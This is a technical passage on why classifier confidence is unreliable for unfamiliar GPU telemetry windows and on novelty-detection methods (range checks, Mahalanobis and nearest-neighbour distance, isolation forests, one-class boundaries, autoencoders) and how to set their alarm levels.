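Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the weights very weak, because they find it hard to imagine an ordinarily trained network breaking it everywhere. To measure how far out an input must be to get high confidence, they multiplied all the pixel values in random noise images by larger and larger factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 28.1 for one trained on house numbers, and 8.1 and 9.9 for two trained on small photographs.

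They then trained new networks to give every class the same probability on noise. For handwritten digits, the factor rose to 3 × 10^15, which effectively solves the problem. For the two sets of photographs, however, it rose from 8.1 to 45.3 in one and stayed at 9.9 in the other. Calibrators that divide all the scores by a constant don't solve the problem either, because a gap that grows without limit will still grow without limit after the division.

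The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, and a utilisation reading can't exceed 100%. Real power draw has a ceiling too, but a power reading in the wrong unit can be far above it.

A unit error also affects only some features, whereas the theorem scales them all. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a similar result for scaling a single feature. The result requires that every feature affects every class's score in the final region, and that the scaled feature doesn't affect any two classes equally. The second condition ensures that one class ends up with all the probability. Without it, the confidence still settles at a fixed value, but that value may be below 1.

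Ulmer and Cinà also considered averaging the predictions of several networks, a common way to measure uncertainty. Each network's prediction settles at a fixed value far from the training data, so the average and the usual measures of disagreement between networks do too. If three of five networks settle at 1 and two at 0, the average settles at 0.6. The average may well be less confident than a single network, but it doesn't become less confident as the input moves even farther away.

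### Kernel machines

A kernel machine compares a new input with stored training examples, and each example contributes less the further away it is. Hein and colleagues analysed a common version in which the contribution of an example at distance r is proportional to e^(−γr²), where the constant γ controls how fast it fades. Far from all the examples, every class's score approaches zero, so the class probabilities become nearly equal.

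They also worked out how far is far enough. With K classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K as soon as the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) × ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between the weights that two classes give to the examples. For two classes with γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, this distance is about 2.9. Every input further away than that gets a probability between 0.49 and 0.51.

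Most people would want this behaviour, but a constant term can prevent it. Many kernel models have one, and far from the data it is the only term that remains. If it contributes log-odds of 2.2, every input far enough from the data gets a score of 0.9.

A related model shows where such a constant can come from. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, describe a classifier that mixes a prior probability for each class with the labels of nearby examples:

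P(class | x) = (s × prior + weight of nearby examples of the class) / (s + weight of all nearby examples)

The number s sets the strength of the prior. With s = 1, a prior of 0.5 and twenty nearby training runs of weight 1, the score is 20.5/21, or 0.98. If the input moves away until each run has a weight of 0.001, the score falls to 0.52/1.02, or 0.51. The weights all shrink together, as the densities did under Bayes' rule, but s stays fixed, so the score now depends on the size of the weights.

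The score goes back to the prior, which isn't always 0.5. In the GPU collection, 62% of the runs are training, so a model that took its prior from the run counts would give unfamiliar inputs a score of about 0.62. At a site where 95% of the work belongs to one class, it would give them a confidence of 0.95. Even when the score falls to 0.5, it looks the same as the score of a familiar input for which the classes overlap.

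### Random forests

A decision tree only checks whether each feature it uses is above or below certain thresholds. If the highest threshold for mean power in any of the trees is 310 watts, then readings of 320, 1,000 and 320,000 watts are above every threshold. With the other features unchanged, they end up in the same leaves and get the same score. An extreme value of one feature therefore has no more effect than a value just above its highest threshold.

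This keeps a forest's confidence from growing unchecked, as it does in logistic regression, but it doesn't make that confidence low. If the highest-power windows in the training data all came from training runs, the power features of a window recorded in milliwatts instead of watts will look like strong evidence of training. That evidence may also be counted many times, because 13 of the 166 features in Rahman and Tajdari's classifier are plain statistics of power draw, and most of them would be a thousand times too large.

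A forest becomes less confident when features conflict. The memory use of a very large model with a single user might resemble a large training run, while its power draw resembles light inference. Trees that rely mainly on memory would then disagree with trees that rely mainly on power. If 220 trees give 0.95 and 180 give 0.05, the forest's score is

(220 × 0.95 + 180 × 0.05) / 400 = 0.545

If both groups of features had pointed to training, all 400 trees might have given 0.95, even if the window was very unusual in other ways. Each tree tests few of a window's features, and unusual values in the others don't affect its output. If each test halved the roughly 21,000 windows in the training portion, the tree would be down to two windows after 13 or 14 tests.

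Looking at the individual trees doesn't reveal the cause of a low score either. Most of the GPU classifier's trees give a value near 0 or 1, rather than near 0.5, even where the classes overlap, so a familiar but ambiguous window can produce the same 220-to-180 split as an unfamiliar one.

### Tests with altered hospital records

Hospital records are fairly similar to telemetry windows, because both consist of readings over time that people reduce to summary statistics. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models on data from the first 48 hours to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. They took 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and divided the records into seven overlapping stretches of time. For each measurement in each stretch, they computed the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and number of readings, giving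 588 features. One dataset had 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital, and the other had 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States.

The researchers imitated corrupted data by multiplying one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 in every test record. They repeated this for 100 different features with each factor and model. They used the AUROC to measure whether a model was less certain about the altered records than about the originals. Here, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered record gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen original, so guessing would give 0.5.

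For most models, the AUROC fell as the factor grew and ended well below 0.5, meaning that these models were typically more confident about a patient after one of the patient's values was multiplied by 10,000. The result held for several measures of uncertainty, including disagreement between networks, as expected from the proof for single features. In telemetry, confusing watts with milliwatts changes a value by a factor of 1,000, though a factor that large may sound artificial for a hospital.

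Four methods did better. Two of them only model what ordinary records look like and don't predict deaths. Another was an ensemble of networks whose training encourages them to differ from one another. The fourth, a type of Bayesian network, was poor at predicting deaths, with an AUROC of 0.63 in one collection and 0.61 in the other, while most other models reached about 0.84. Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its uncertainty came from having learned too little, which would make it a poor model to copy.

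They also tested more realistic changes by removing one group of patients at a time from the training data, such as people with epilepsy or thyroid disorders, and checking whether the models were less certain about that group. Newborns stood out clearly, but no model reliably picked out the other groups. Even the two methods that model ordinary records failed to do so, perhaps because the removed patients were scattered among the rest. So multiplying a feature by 10,000 is an easier test than many real changes, yet most of the classifiers failed it.

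For emergency admissions in Boston, the models barely detected that the group was new, and they predicted deaths less well, with AUROCs of about 0.71 to 0.75. But emergency admissions made up 87% of the training data, so removing them also left much less data for training. The group's novelty may therefore not be the main reason for the errors.

High confidence on unfamiliar data is sometimes justified. The two hospital collections barely overlapped when plotted together, yet most of the neural networks trained on one still predicted deaths in the other with an AUROC of about 0.87. However, the networks' confidence didn't indicate which kinds of difference would make their predictions worse.

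### Calibration when the data change gradually

Most changes at a data centre are smaller than a factor of 1,000. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) studied how calibration changes as inputs gradually move away from the training data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They distorted photographs in 16 ways at five levels of intensity, and also tested text and a table of online advertisements. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the change grew, whichever method they used.

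The advertising data are the closest to telemetry. They contain 37 million examples, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, for predicting whether someone will click. The researchers replaced category values with random ones at increasing rates, which roughly imitates how new values appear and old ones disappear over time. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome.

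One of the methods was temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. It works well as long as new data resemble the held-out data. On the altered advertising data, it gave worse Brier scores than no correction. Evidently, a constant that works well for last year's jobs can worsen the probabilities for this year's, and checking it on last year's held-out windows would not reveal the problem.

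Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks was the most reliable method in most of these tests, and five networks gave most of the benefit. This is mildly encouraging for random forests, which also average many models. But Ovadia and colleagues tested only neural networks, and even the averages became less reliable as the changes grew.

### Why confidence still carries some information

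On standard image tests, confidence picks out unfamiliar inputs considerably better than guessing would. Pearce and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99, and methods designed to measure uncertainty usually add only 0.01 to 0.05. Confidence also tended to fall on unfamiliar inputs in the networks of Hein and colleagues. One that they trained on photographs had an average confidence of 0.95 on new photographs of the same kinds, 0.80 on pictures of house numbers and 0.83 on noise. However, a confidence of 0.80 would still look convincing to most users.

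Pearce and colleagues explain this through the last step of a network. By then, the earlier layers have turned the input into a list of numbers z, and the score of class k is

(length of w_k) × (length of z) × cos(angle between w_k and z)

where w_k is the class's list of weights. Training tends to spread the classes evenly and to pull the examples of each class into a tight cluster along its own direction. The space between the clusters, where confidence is low, stays mostly empty. Training also turns the earlier layers into a filter for features that separate the classes. An unfamiliar image usually has few of these features, or has them in odd combinations, so z is short or points between the classes.

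If two classes have weights of length 1 that point in opposite directions, the log-odds for a class are twice the length of z times the cosine of the angle between z and that class's weights. A familiar image might have a z of length 3 that points in the same direction as its class's weights, which gives log-odds of 6 and a confidence of 0.998. If an unfamiliar image has a z of length 0.5 in the same direction, its confidence is 0.73. If its z has length 3 but the cosine is 0.1, its confidence is 0.65.

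The same formula explains the result of Hein and colleagues. Multiplying an input by a large number also makes z longer, and at length 30 the confidence is practically 1. Confidence falls when an input lacks the features the network learned to detect, and rises when it has them in exaggerated form. A window with no regular rhythm might therefore lower confidence, while a power reading in milliwatts might raise it.

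To test the filter idea, Pearce and colleagues fed about 100 million random black-and-white patterns to a network trained on small handwritten digits. The patterns that received the highest confidence contained recognisable traces of digits. In another experiment, they fixed the directions of the class weights before training in some networks and let another learn them. All the networks classified about 99.5% of digits correctly, but confidence picked out unfamiliar images well only when the directions were evenly spread or learned during training. Accuracy on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to how confidence will behave on unfamiliar data.

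Confidence also failed without extrapolation, when the filter gave unfamiliar images the same z as familiar ones. No calculation on z can recover a difference that the filter has removed. In networks trained from scratch, Pearce and colleagues attributed an average AUROC loss of 0.074 to this overlap and a smaller loss of 0.042 to images in regions of excessive confidence.

These findings probably apply only partly to telemetry. Pearce and colleagues studied images with bounded pixel values and compared very different datasets. They argue that the filter needs rich inputs to extract features from, and that it fails to develop when there are only a few simple inputs. A telemetry classifier receives a table of 166 already extracted numbers, some with no upper limit, which seems closer to the hospital records than to the photographs.

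### New sources and new classes in tables

More recently, Wu and colleagues tested TabPFN, a neural network for tables that takes labelled examples and a new row as input and predicts the row's class without further training. They used 14 tables in which each row comes from a particular source, such as a person or a period of time. For each table, they left one class out of the labelled examples and took all the test rows from new sources. A useful uncertainty score would be low for rows from known classes, even when the source is new, and high for rows from the missing class.

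Confidence was barely better than guessing at detecting new classes, with an average AUROC of 0.57. On four of the tables, the AUROC was between 0.13 and 0.24, which means that confidence was usually higher for new classes than for known ones. One of these tables contains recordings of hand gestures. Its median confidence was 0.98 for known classes from familiar people, 0.51 for known classes from new people, and 0.76 for the class that TabPFN had never seen. Rejecting low-confidence rows as a new class would have mostly rejected rows from known classes.

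In telemetry, a new source could be a new GPU model, and a new class could be a kind of work that nobody recorded. If a classifier behaved as TabPFN did on the gestures, it would assign lower confidence to an ordinary training run on a new GPU than to an entirely unknown program on the same GPU.

The effect was smaller for models that learn in the conventional way. Moving from familiar to new sources lowered the AUROC of confidence by about 0.09 for TabPFN and two similar models, but by 0.05 for CatBoost (which builds decision trees one after another) and 0.02 for a conventional neural network. On a table of fetal heart recordings, TabPFN's confidence also fell much more steeply with distance from the examples than that of tree-based models. This fits the way trees extend their outermost leaves, although a random forest might not behave quite like CatBoost.

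Wu and colleagues use the formula with the prior as a simplified description of TabPFN, and it accounts for the drop in confidence on new people's gestures. But on three other tables, TabPFN gave higher confidence to rows further from the examples, which the formula doesn't predict.

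## How can an input be compared with the training data?

A classifier's confidence can be low on familiar windows and high on unfamiliar ones, so a monitor needs a separate test of whether a window resembles the reference data, which are recordings of known work. Such a test ignores the classes and gives each window a novelty score, which measures how much the window differs from the reference data. It raises an alarm if the score is too high. For the GPU classifier, the obvious reference data are the 26,496 windows used to develop it.

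### Units, timing and physical limits

A monitor can reject some windows without reference data because the hardware limits the values each reading can take. Rahman and Tajdari give the unit of each of their nine readings, so a monitor can check the values against those limits.

| Reading | Unit | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Compute utilisation, memory utilisation | per cent | 0 to 100 |
| Memory in use | megabytes | 0 to the card's capacity (6 to 192 gigabytes in the collection) |
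| Power draw | watts | above 0, up to somewhat more than the card's rated power |
| Temperature | degrees Celsius | about the temperature of the cooling air, up to the card's shutdown point |
| Compute clock, memory clock | megahertz | 0 to the card's maximum |
| Traffic to and from the GPU | megabytes per second | 0 to the capacity of the link |

The power limit should be somewhat above the rated power because short bursts above that rating can be genuine. Checking each of the 270 readings in a window against two limits requires 540 comparisons, which take almost no computing time.

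These limits only catch errors that produce impossible values. If a power draw of 180 watts is recorded in milliwatts, it reads as 180,000 watts, which is impossible, so the check catches it. But the check misses utilisation stored as a fraction, where a busy GPU reads 0.9 instead of 90 and looks almost idle. It also misses an idle card at 30 degrees Celsius that is recorded in Fahrenheit, because the reading of 86 is plausible for a busy card in Celsius.

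Timing needs a separate check because every value in a window can be correct even when the readings are too close together. Suppose a site polls twice a second and its software still treats 30 readings as a window. The window then covers 15 seconds, and the reading five places back is only 2.5 seconds old. For a job whose power rises and falls smoothly every ten seconds, the correlation at five places would be about 0 instead of −1. Comparing the spacing of the timestamps with the expected spacing reveals the error.

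### One feature at a time

The next test compares each feature with its range in the reference data. For mean power, for example, 0.05% of the reference values fall below the lower limit and 0.05% fall above the upper limit. These limits, called quantiles, are safer than the minimum and maximum, which a single corrupted window can distort. With 26,496 windows, about 13 lie beyond each limit. A run supplies 19 windows on average, so one odd run could still determine a limit.

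Each test then fails on only 0.1% of ordinary windows, but there are 166 of them. If the features were independent, the chance that an ordinary window fails at least one test would be

1 − 0.999^166 = 0.153

So 15.3% of ordinary windows would raise an alarm. This is the multiplicity problem.

Correlation changes the share of ordinary windows that fail at least one test, because correlated features tend to fail together. An ordinary window fails 166 × 0.001 = 0.166 tests on average, whether or not the features are correlated. The share of windows that fail any test is therefore 0.166 divided by the average number of failures in a failing window. It can range from 0.1%, if all 166 features always fail together, to 16.6%, if no two ever do.

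The GPU classifier's features are far from independent. A brief spike in power can raise the maximum, range, standard deviation, skew and kurtosis of the power readings together. If ordinary windows that failed at least one test failed five on average, 3.3% of all ordinary windows would raise an alarm. Finding the real share requires running all the tests on held-out windows of known work and counting how many windows raise an alarm.

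Stricter limits would reduce the alarms, but they are hard to estimate. To guarantee an overall false-alarm rate of at most 1%, however the tests are correlated, each test may fail on only 1%/166, or 0.006%, of ordinary windows. In this collection that is fewer than two windows per feature, so the limits would depend almost entirely on the most extreme recordings.

Another option is to combine the features into one number with a single alarm level. Chen and colleagues do this in their anomaly detector for GPU servers. They convert each feature to a z-score, its distance from the mean in standard deviations, and average the absolute values over all features. This took about a millisecond per window.

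However, an average can hide a large error in a single feature. If all 166 features follow bell curves, the average absolute z-score of an ordinary window is about 0.80. Moving one feature ten standard deviations from its mean raises that average only to about 0.85. The largest z-score would make this error obvious, but it reveals little about a window in which many features are slightly off. A monitor can use both numbers if it counts the false alarms from the two together.

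Neither number detects an unusual combination of ordinary values.

### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a window is from the centre of the reference data, taking into account how the features normally vary together. If x is the window's list of features, μ the list of their means and Σ their covariance matrix (a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together), then

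D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

For two standardised features, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with correlation r and values z₁ and z₂, this becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose that memory use and power draw have a correlation of 0.9 in the reference data because large models were always busy. A window at (2, 2) is two standard deviations above the mean in both. A window at (2, −2) has high memory use and low power draw, as might happen when a very large model serves one user.

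- For (2, 2), D² = (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 4.2
- For (2, −2), D² = (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80

The windows (2, 2) and (2, −2) both pass range checks because every value is within two standard deviations of its mean. If the features follow a joint bell curve, about 12% of ordinary windows are more unusual than (2, 2), but only about 4 in 10^18 are more unusual than (2, −2).

The calculation takes little compute, but the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ doesn't exist for the GPU classifier's full feature set, because 18 of the features are differences between other features. For each of the nine signals, the range is the maximum minus the minimum, and the interquartile range is the 75th percentile minus the 25th. Without these 18, there are at most 148 independent directions. Because they add no information, a monitor can drop them from the distance and separately check that the subtractions still hold. For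 example, a range of 900 watts in a window with a minimum of 100 watts and a maximum of 400 watts suggests a software fault.

Chen and colleagues avoid the missing inverse with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the features with uncorrelated combinations of them, ordered by variance. They keep enough combinations to retain 95% of the variance and use these to compute the Mahalanobis distance, which took about 0.015 seconds per window.

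The discarded combinations can be the most useful for spotting novelty. In the example with memory and power, the sum of the two features carries 1.9/2, or 95%, of the variance, and the difference carries the other 5%. A monitor that keeps only the sum maps (2, −2) to 0, the centre of the data. The squared distance of that point falls from 80 to 0, while that of (2, 2) stays at 4.2.

Removing redundant readings can have the same effect. When two readings had a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5, Chen and colleagues kept one and dropped the other. This saved storage and kept most of the information about normal behaviour. But with only one of the two readings, a monitor can't detect that their usual relationship has broken down.

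Mahalanobis distance also assumes that normal work forms a single cluster. Suppose half the reference windows come from jobs near 100 watts and half from jobs near 600 watts, and each group has a standard deviation of 10 watts. The overall mean is 350 watts, so a steady job at 350 watts would get a distance of 0, even though the reference data contains no job like it.

The remedy is to compute the distance to the centre of each kind of work and use the smallest. The job at 350 watts is then 25 standard deviations from either centre. However, the GPU collection has only about nine runs for each workload, too few to reliably estimate the 13,861 different entries in a covariance matrix for 166 features. A more realistic choice is to give each workload its own centre and estimate one shared matrix from all the deviations around those centres.

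### Distance to the nearest recording

To find the nearest-neighbour distance, the monitor compares the new window with every reference window and takes the distance to the closest one. This method needs no centres or covariance matrices, and it suits telemetry with many kinds of normal work because a window only has to resemble one of them. The job at 350 watts would be about 250 watts from the closest reference window.

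The method also handles correlation without a formula. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the centre in plain distance, but (2, 2) has reference windows all around it, while the closest window to (2, −2) would probably be about one and a half units away.

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, worked out a version for environmental maps, where a model trained on a few sampled places makes predictions for a whole continent. Their procedure carries over to telemetry:

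1. Standardise each feature with the mean and standard deviation of the training data.
2. Multiply it by its importance in the trained model.
3. Find the distance from the new point to the nearest training point.
4. Divide by the average distance between pairs of training points.

The resulting dissimilarity index is 0 for an exact copy of a training point, and above 1 if the nearest training point is further away than the average distance between training points. In the paper's example, the nearest point is 2.46 units away and the average distance is 2.29, so the index is 1.07. The job at 350 watts would have an index close to 1, while ordinary windows near 100 or 600 would have one close to 0.

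To learn which values are normal, Meyer and Pebesma also compute the index for the training points themselves, using only neighbours from a different cross-validation group. This precaution is essential for telemetry because consecutive windows overlap, so a window's nearest neighbour will often come from its own run. Unless the monitor excludes that run, it will greatly underestimate ordinary distances and raise alarms on new runs of familiar work.

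The weights in step 2 keep irrelevant features from masking important ones. For two random windows with 166 independent standardised features, the squared distance averages 332 and typically varies by about 36. A difference of five standard deviations in one decisive feature adds 25, which is less than this typical variation.

Meyer and Pebesma measure a feature's importance by shuffling its values and recording how much the model's error grows. This may work badly for groups of similar features. If only one of the 13 statistics of power draw is shuffled, the forest can rely on the other 12, so all 13 may get low weights even though power matters a great deal. Shuffling the group together would give a weight that better reflects the importance of power.

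An input can also be close to a single training point by chance. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) notes that the distance to one training point doesn't reflect how many others are nearby, and adds a count of the training points within the alarm distance. For telemetry, counting runs makes more sense than counting windows, because ten neighbouring windows from one faulty recording are no better evidence than one.

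Comparing a new window with all 26,496 reference windows takes about 4.4 million subtractions, one for each of the 166 features in each reference window. An ordinary computer can do this well within the 15 seconds before the next window. The monitor also has to store the reference data. A much larger collection would need a faster search method or a selection of representative windows.

### Isolation forests

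An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a window from the rest. To build one tree, the software draws a small sample of reference windows, usually 256. It picks a feature at random and cuts the sample in two at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. It repeats this on each part until every window is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit, usually eight cuts deep.

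A new window follows the cuts down each tree. Windows in sparse regions tend to end up alone after a few cuts, while windows in crowded regions need many. The usual score is

score = 2^(−h/c)

where h is the average number of cuts over all trees, including an estimate of those beyond the depth limit. The constant c is the average for a random tree, about 10.2 for samples of 256. A window that needs 10.2 cuts scores 0.5, and one that needs only five scores 0.71.

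One forest can cover very different kinds of normal work. Kimpson fitted a forest of 500 trees to 25 features from five-second windows of a GPU's supply current during decode, prefill and idling. The forest flagged only 1 of 170 prefill windows, but it had also been fitted to those windows. When he left prefill out of the fit, the forest flagged all 170, as it should for an activity that was new to it.

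The score measures an input's novelty but doesn't identify its class. Kimpson's forest was built without examples of training workloads or non-AI computing, and both scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

With 166 features, an isolation forest is poor at detecting a fault in just one. A path of eight random cuts has less than a 5% chance of including any particular feature, and a tree can't detect the fault if its path leaves out the faulty feature. With Kimpson's 25 features, the chance of inclusion is about 28%. Range checks should therefore come before an isolation forest, and they take far less computation. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an isolation forest took about 0.08 seconds per window and was the slowest of their three detectors, though extracting the features took much longer, about 1.5 seconds.

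Isolation forests can also miss a window that falls in a gap between kinds of work. Once a cut has separated the jobs at 100 watts from those at 600, every later cut on power falls inside one of the two groups. A window at 350 watts then ends up in the same place as the outermost window of one group and gets the same score. *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (2025) similarly concludes from a mathematical analysis that isolation forests are less sensitive than nearest-neighbour distance to anomalies in the middle of the data.

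Cutting one feature at a time also creates areas where unusual inputs look normal. Suppose one kind of work has high memory use and low power, and another has the reverse. A window that is high in both shares its memory range with the first group and its power range with the second, so random cuts take longer to isolate it. *Extended Isolation Forest* (2018) calls such areas "ghost" regions and shows that slanted cuts, which involve several features at once, remove them. Slanted cuts should also suit correlated features. *Functional Isolation Forest* (2019) notes that ordinary cuts divide the data into boxes, which fit an elliptical cloud badly.

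### One-class boundaries

A one-class model learns from examples of a single group, which here is all known work. Isolation forests are one type. Another type draws a boundary around the reference data and flags anything outside it.

The simplest boundary is a sphere with centre a and radius R. One chooses a and R to minimise

R² + C × (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξₙ)

where ξᵢ is the amount by which the squared distance of window i from the centre exceeds R², or zero if the window is inside. The constant C is the price of leaving windows outside, and no more than 1/C of them can end up there. If C is 0.01, for example, the sphere may exclude up to 100 windows. Without this allowance, a single corrupted recording could inflate the sphere.

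A single sphere, like a single Mahalanobis distance, works poorly when the training data contains several kinds of work. A kernel version solves this by replacing plain distance with the similarity that kernel machines use, e^(−γr²), which falls as the distance r grows. The boundary can then split into separate regions around the jobs at 100 watts and those at 600 watts.

The result depends heavily on γ. If γ is too small, the regions accepted as familiar merge and cover the gap between them, and if it is too large, each recording gets its own tiny region and new runs of familiar work fall outside. Holding out whole runs shows whether the regions are too small, but checking whether they are too large requires holding out whole kinds of work.

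Fitting the boundary takes a lot of computation and memory, because the standard method compares every pair of reference windows. For 26,496 windows, that produces about 700 million values, or 5.6 gigabytes. Checking a new window takes much less, because only the reference windows on or outside the boundary affect the result. Kernel boundaries therefore seem best for a moderate number of features and a reference collection that rarely changes.

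### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. Training on known work teaches it to rebuild familiar windows accurately. The novelty score is the average squared difference between the n features and their reconstructions:

error = (1/n) × Σ (feature − reconstruction)²

This method relies on the network rebuilding unfamiliar windows badly. In the example with memory and power, PCA acts as the simplest autoencoder if it keeps only the diagonal along which both features rise together. It rebuilds the point (2, −2) as (0, 0), so the mean squared error is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The distance within the retained part did not detect this window at all.

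But (2, 2) and (200, 200) both have an error of 0. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that for PCA and fully trained linear autoencoders, any input that is a combination of the retained directions has zero error, no matter how far it is from the data.

ReLU autoencoders can fail in the same way, since they too become linear far enough from the data. Bouman and Heskes trained small networks on clouds of 100 points each and found that they reconstructed points almost perfectly in large areas well outside the data. With two clouds, one such area lay in the gap between the clouds. Networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs level off, extrapolated less but still had low errors in the gap.

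Bouman and Heskes found similar failures with images. An autoencoder trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s rebuilt an artificial shape with an error of 0.014, although the lowest error for any real training image was 8.47. The shape didn't look like any of the three digits. The researchers had searched for such inputs, so their results don't show how often an ordinary unfamiliar input would go undetected. The blind areas also varied with the digits and the random starting values, and some vanished and reappeared from one round of training to the next. An autoencoder that passed its tests may therefore have new blind areas after retraining.

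For telemetry with several kinds of work, a low error should not count as proof that a window is familiar. A monitor can add a distance test on the compressed numbers, which would easily catch (200, 200). With PCA, the distance test covers the retained directions and the error covers the discarded ones. Bouman and Heskes warn that distances in the compressed space don't always work for nonlinear networks, so nearest-neighbour distance on the original features is a safer second test.

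### Which readings and features to check

A monitor needs to check both the raw readings and the features it computes from them. Idle gaps can produce unfamiliar features from ordinary readings, while some features hide faults in the readings. For example, a median of 600 watts doesn't change if one of the 30 readings is impossibly high.

Computing a feature can also involve dividing by zero. When an idle GPU draws 100 watts, the ratio of power to utilisation is 100/0, which is undefined. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0/0 for a signal that stays at zero, and the usual formula for skew gives 0/0 for any constant signal. Depending on the software, the feature may become zero, infinity or a missing value. If the reference data and the live system handle these cases differently, an ordinary idle GPU will look new.

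Checking every feature raises some alarms about features that the classifier doesn't use. For example, Rahman and Tajdari separate training from inference with a forest that receives no absolute levels, so an unfamiliar memory level can't directly affect it. Their other forest does receive absolute levels, so each forest needs a check on its own features.

Even a check limited to features that the classifier uses can raise alarms about inputs that the classifier labels correctly. The B200 has 192 gigabytes of memory, while no other GPU in the collection has more than 141. If the reference data left out the B200, a B200 with nearly full memory would fail the range check for memory, and the alarm would correctly indicate a new chip. But when Rahman and Tajdari trained a forest without any B200 recordings, it still labelled more than 99% of the undisguised work on that chip correctly.

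Features that the classifier ignores are still worth checking, because a new kind of work might differ from familiar work only in one of them. For instance, a forest can't learn from a reading that was constant in the training data, so the reading's importance weight would be zero. If that reading later changes, the weighted score stays the same, even though the change may be the only sign that the work is new. Reporting alarms from these features separately is useful, as evidence that something has changed.

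### Is nearly every new window outside the training data?

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, raise an objection that seems to undermine all of these tests. They use a common geometric definition of the training range, the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

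A new point is inside the convex hull of the training data if it equals a weighted average of the training points. A computer can search for weights that reproduce the point exactly, and if there are none, the point is outside. Balestriero and colleagues argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, practically every new point is outside, even if it comes from the same source as the training data.

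If points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions and d is large, a theorem shows that a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of N earlier points unless N is more than about 2^(d/2)/d. The GPU features have at most 148 independent directions, and with d = 148 the threshold is about 10^20 windows. Telemetry isn't spread evenly through a ball, so this figure is only a rough guide, but 26,496 windows are clearly far too few.

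Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took features that a trained network had extracted from images and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. For handwritten digits, the share was 95% with 10 randomly chosen features, 52% with 20 and 14% with 30. For a set of small photographs, the corresponding shares were 92%, 21% and 0%.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the geometric reason, which is that in many dimensions most of the volume lies close to the boundary. In a ball with 148 dimensions, 99.95% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius. The multiplicity problem also explains it. A point is inside the hull only if every feature, and every possible weighted sum of features, falls between the minimum and maximum in the training data. There are unlimited weighted sums, so an ordinary window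 is almost bound to fall outside the range for at least one.

The hull therefore can't serve as an alarm, since it would go off for almost every ordinary window. It is even less useful when there are more features than examples. According to *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020), the examples then lie in a flat slice of the feature space, and a new point almost never falls in that slice. A classifier that extrapolates in this sense also isn't necessarily unreliable, since many classifiers are accurate on test data that are almost entirely outside the hull.

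Distance and density tests still work when ordinary windows fall outside the hull of the reference data. They measure how far a window is from the reference data and compare the result with the distances of ordinary held-out windows. With 148 independent standardised features, the squared distance from the centre averages 148 for ordinary windows and typically varies by about 17. Nearly all of these windows are outside the hull, but their distances are similar, so they don't raise an alarm. If every feature shifts by one standard deviation, the average rises to 296, which is easy to detect.

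Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes part of the objection. He used an autoencoder to reduce the last hidden layer of several image networks to a few dimensions, and found that most test images fell inside the training data's hull in that smaller space. Balestriero and colleagues had measured the hull without unrolling the data in this way. They showed that even data along a single curved line can require an enormous sample before new points fall inside the hull, if the line bends through many dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot also concluded that being inside the hull doesn't seem to be what matters, so both papers count against using the hull as an alarm.

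Reducing data to two dimensions can mislead people who judge novelty by eye. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which lies outside the convex hull of the others, and plotted them in two dimensions using eight common methods. Many corners appeared to be surrounded by the others. Similarly, a new window that appears in the middle of a two-dimensional plot of the reference data may be far from every recording when all the features are compared.

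## How is the alarm level set, and how can the check itself fail?

A novelty score ranks windows from ordinary to unusual, but somebody has to choose the alarm level, the score above which the monitor treats a window as unfamiliar. If the level is too low, ordinary work sets off frequent alarms, and if it is too high, the monitor misses unfamiliar work. The usual approach is to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, score recordings of known work, and set the level so that only that share of the windows exceeds it.

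### Why the level needs its own recordings

These recordings, called the threshold set, have to be separate from those used to fit the novelty model, because a model usually gives lower scores to windows it was fitted on. Nearest-neighbour distance is the extreme case, because every reference window is at distance 0 from itself. A level based on the reference windows would therefore be 0, and practically every new window would exceed it.

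Mahalanobis distance has the same problem. Suppose the software estimates the means and covariance matrix of 148 features from 340 windows that follow a multivariate normal distribution. The squared distances of those 340 windows average about 148, but those of new windows from the same source average about 265, because the estimates also fit chance patterns that new windows don't share. An alarm level that flags 5% of the original windows would flag more than 99% of the new ones.

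The isolation forest in scikit-learn has two built-in ways to set the alarm level, but neither uses separate recordings. One uses a fixed score of 0.5, and the other flags a chosen share of the data used to fit the forest.

### Conformal p-values

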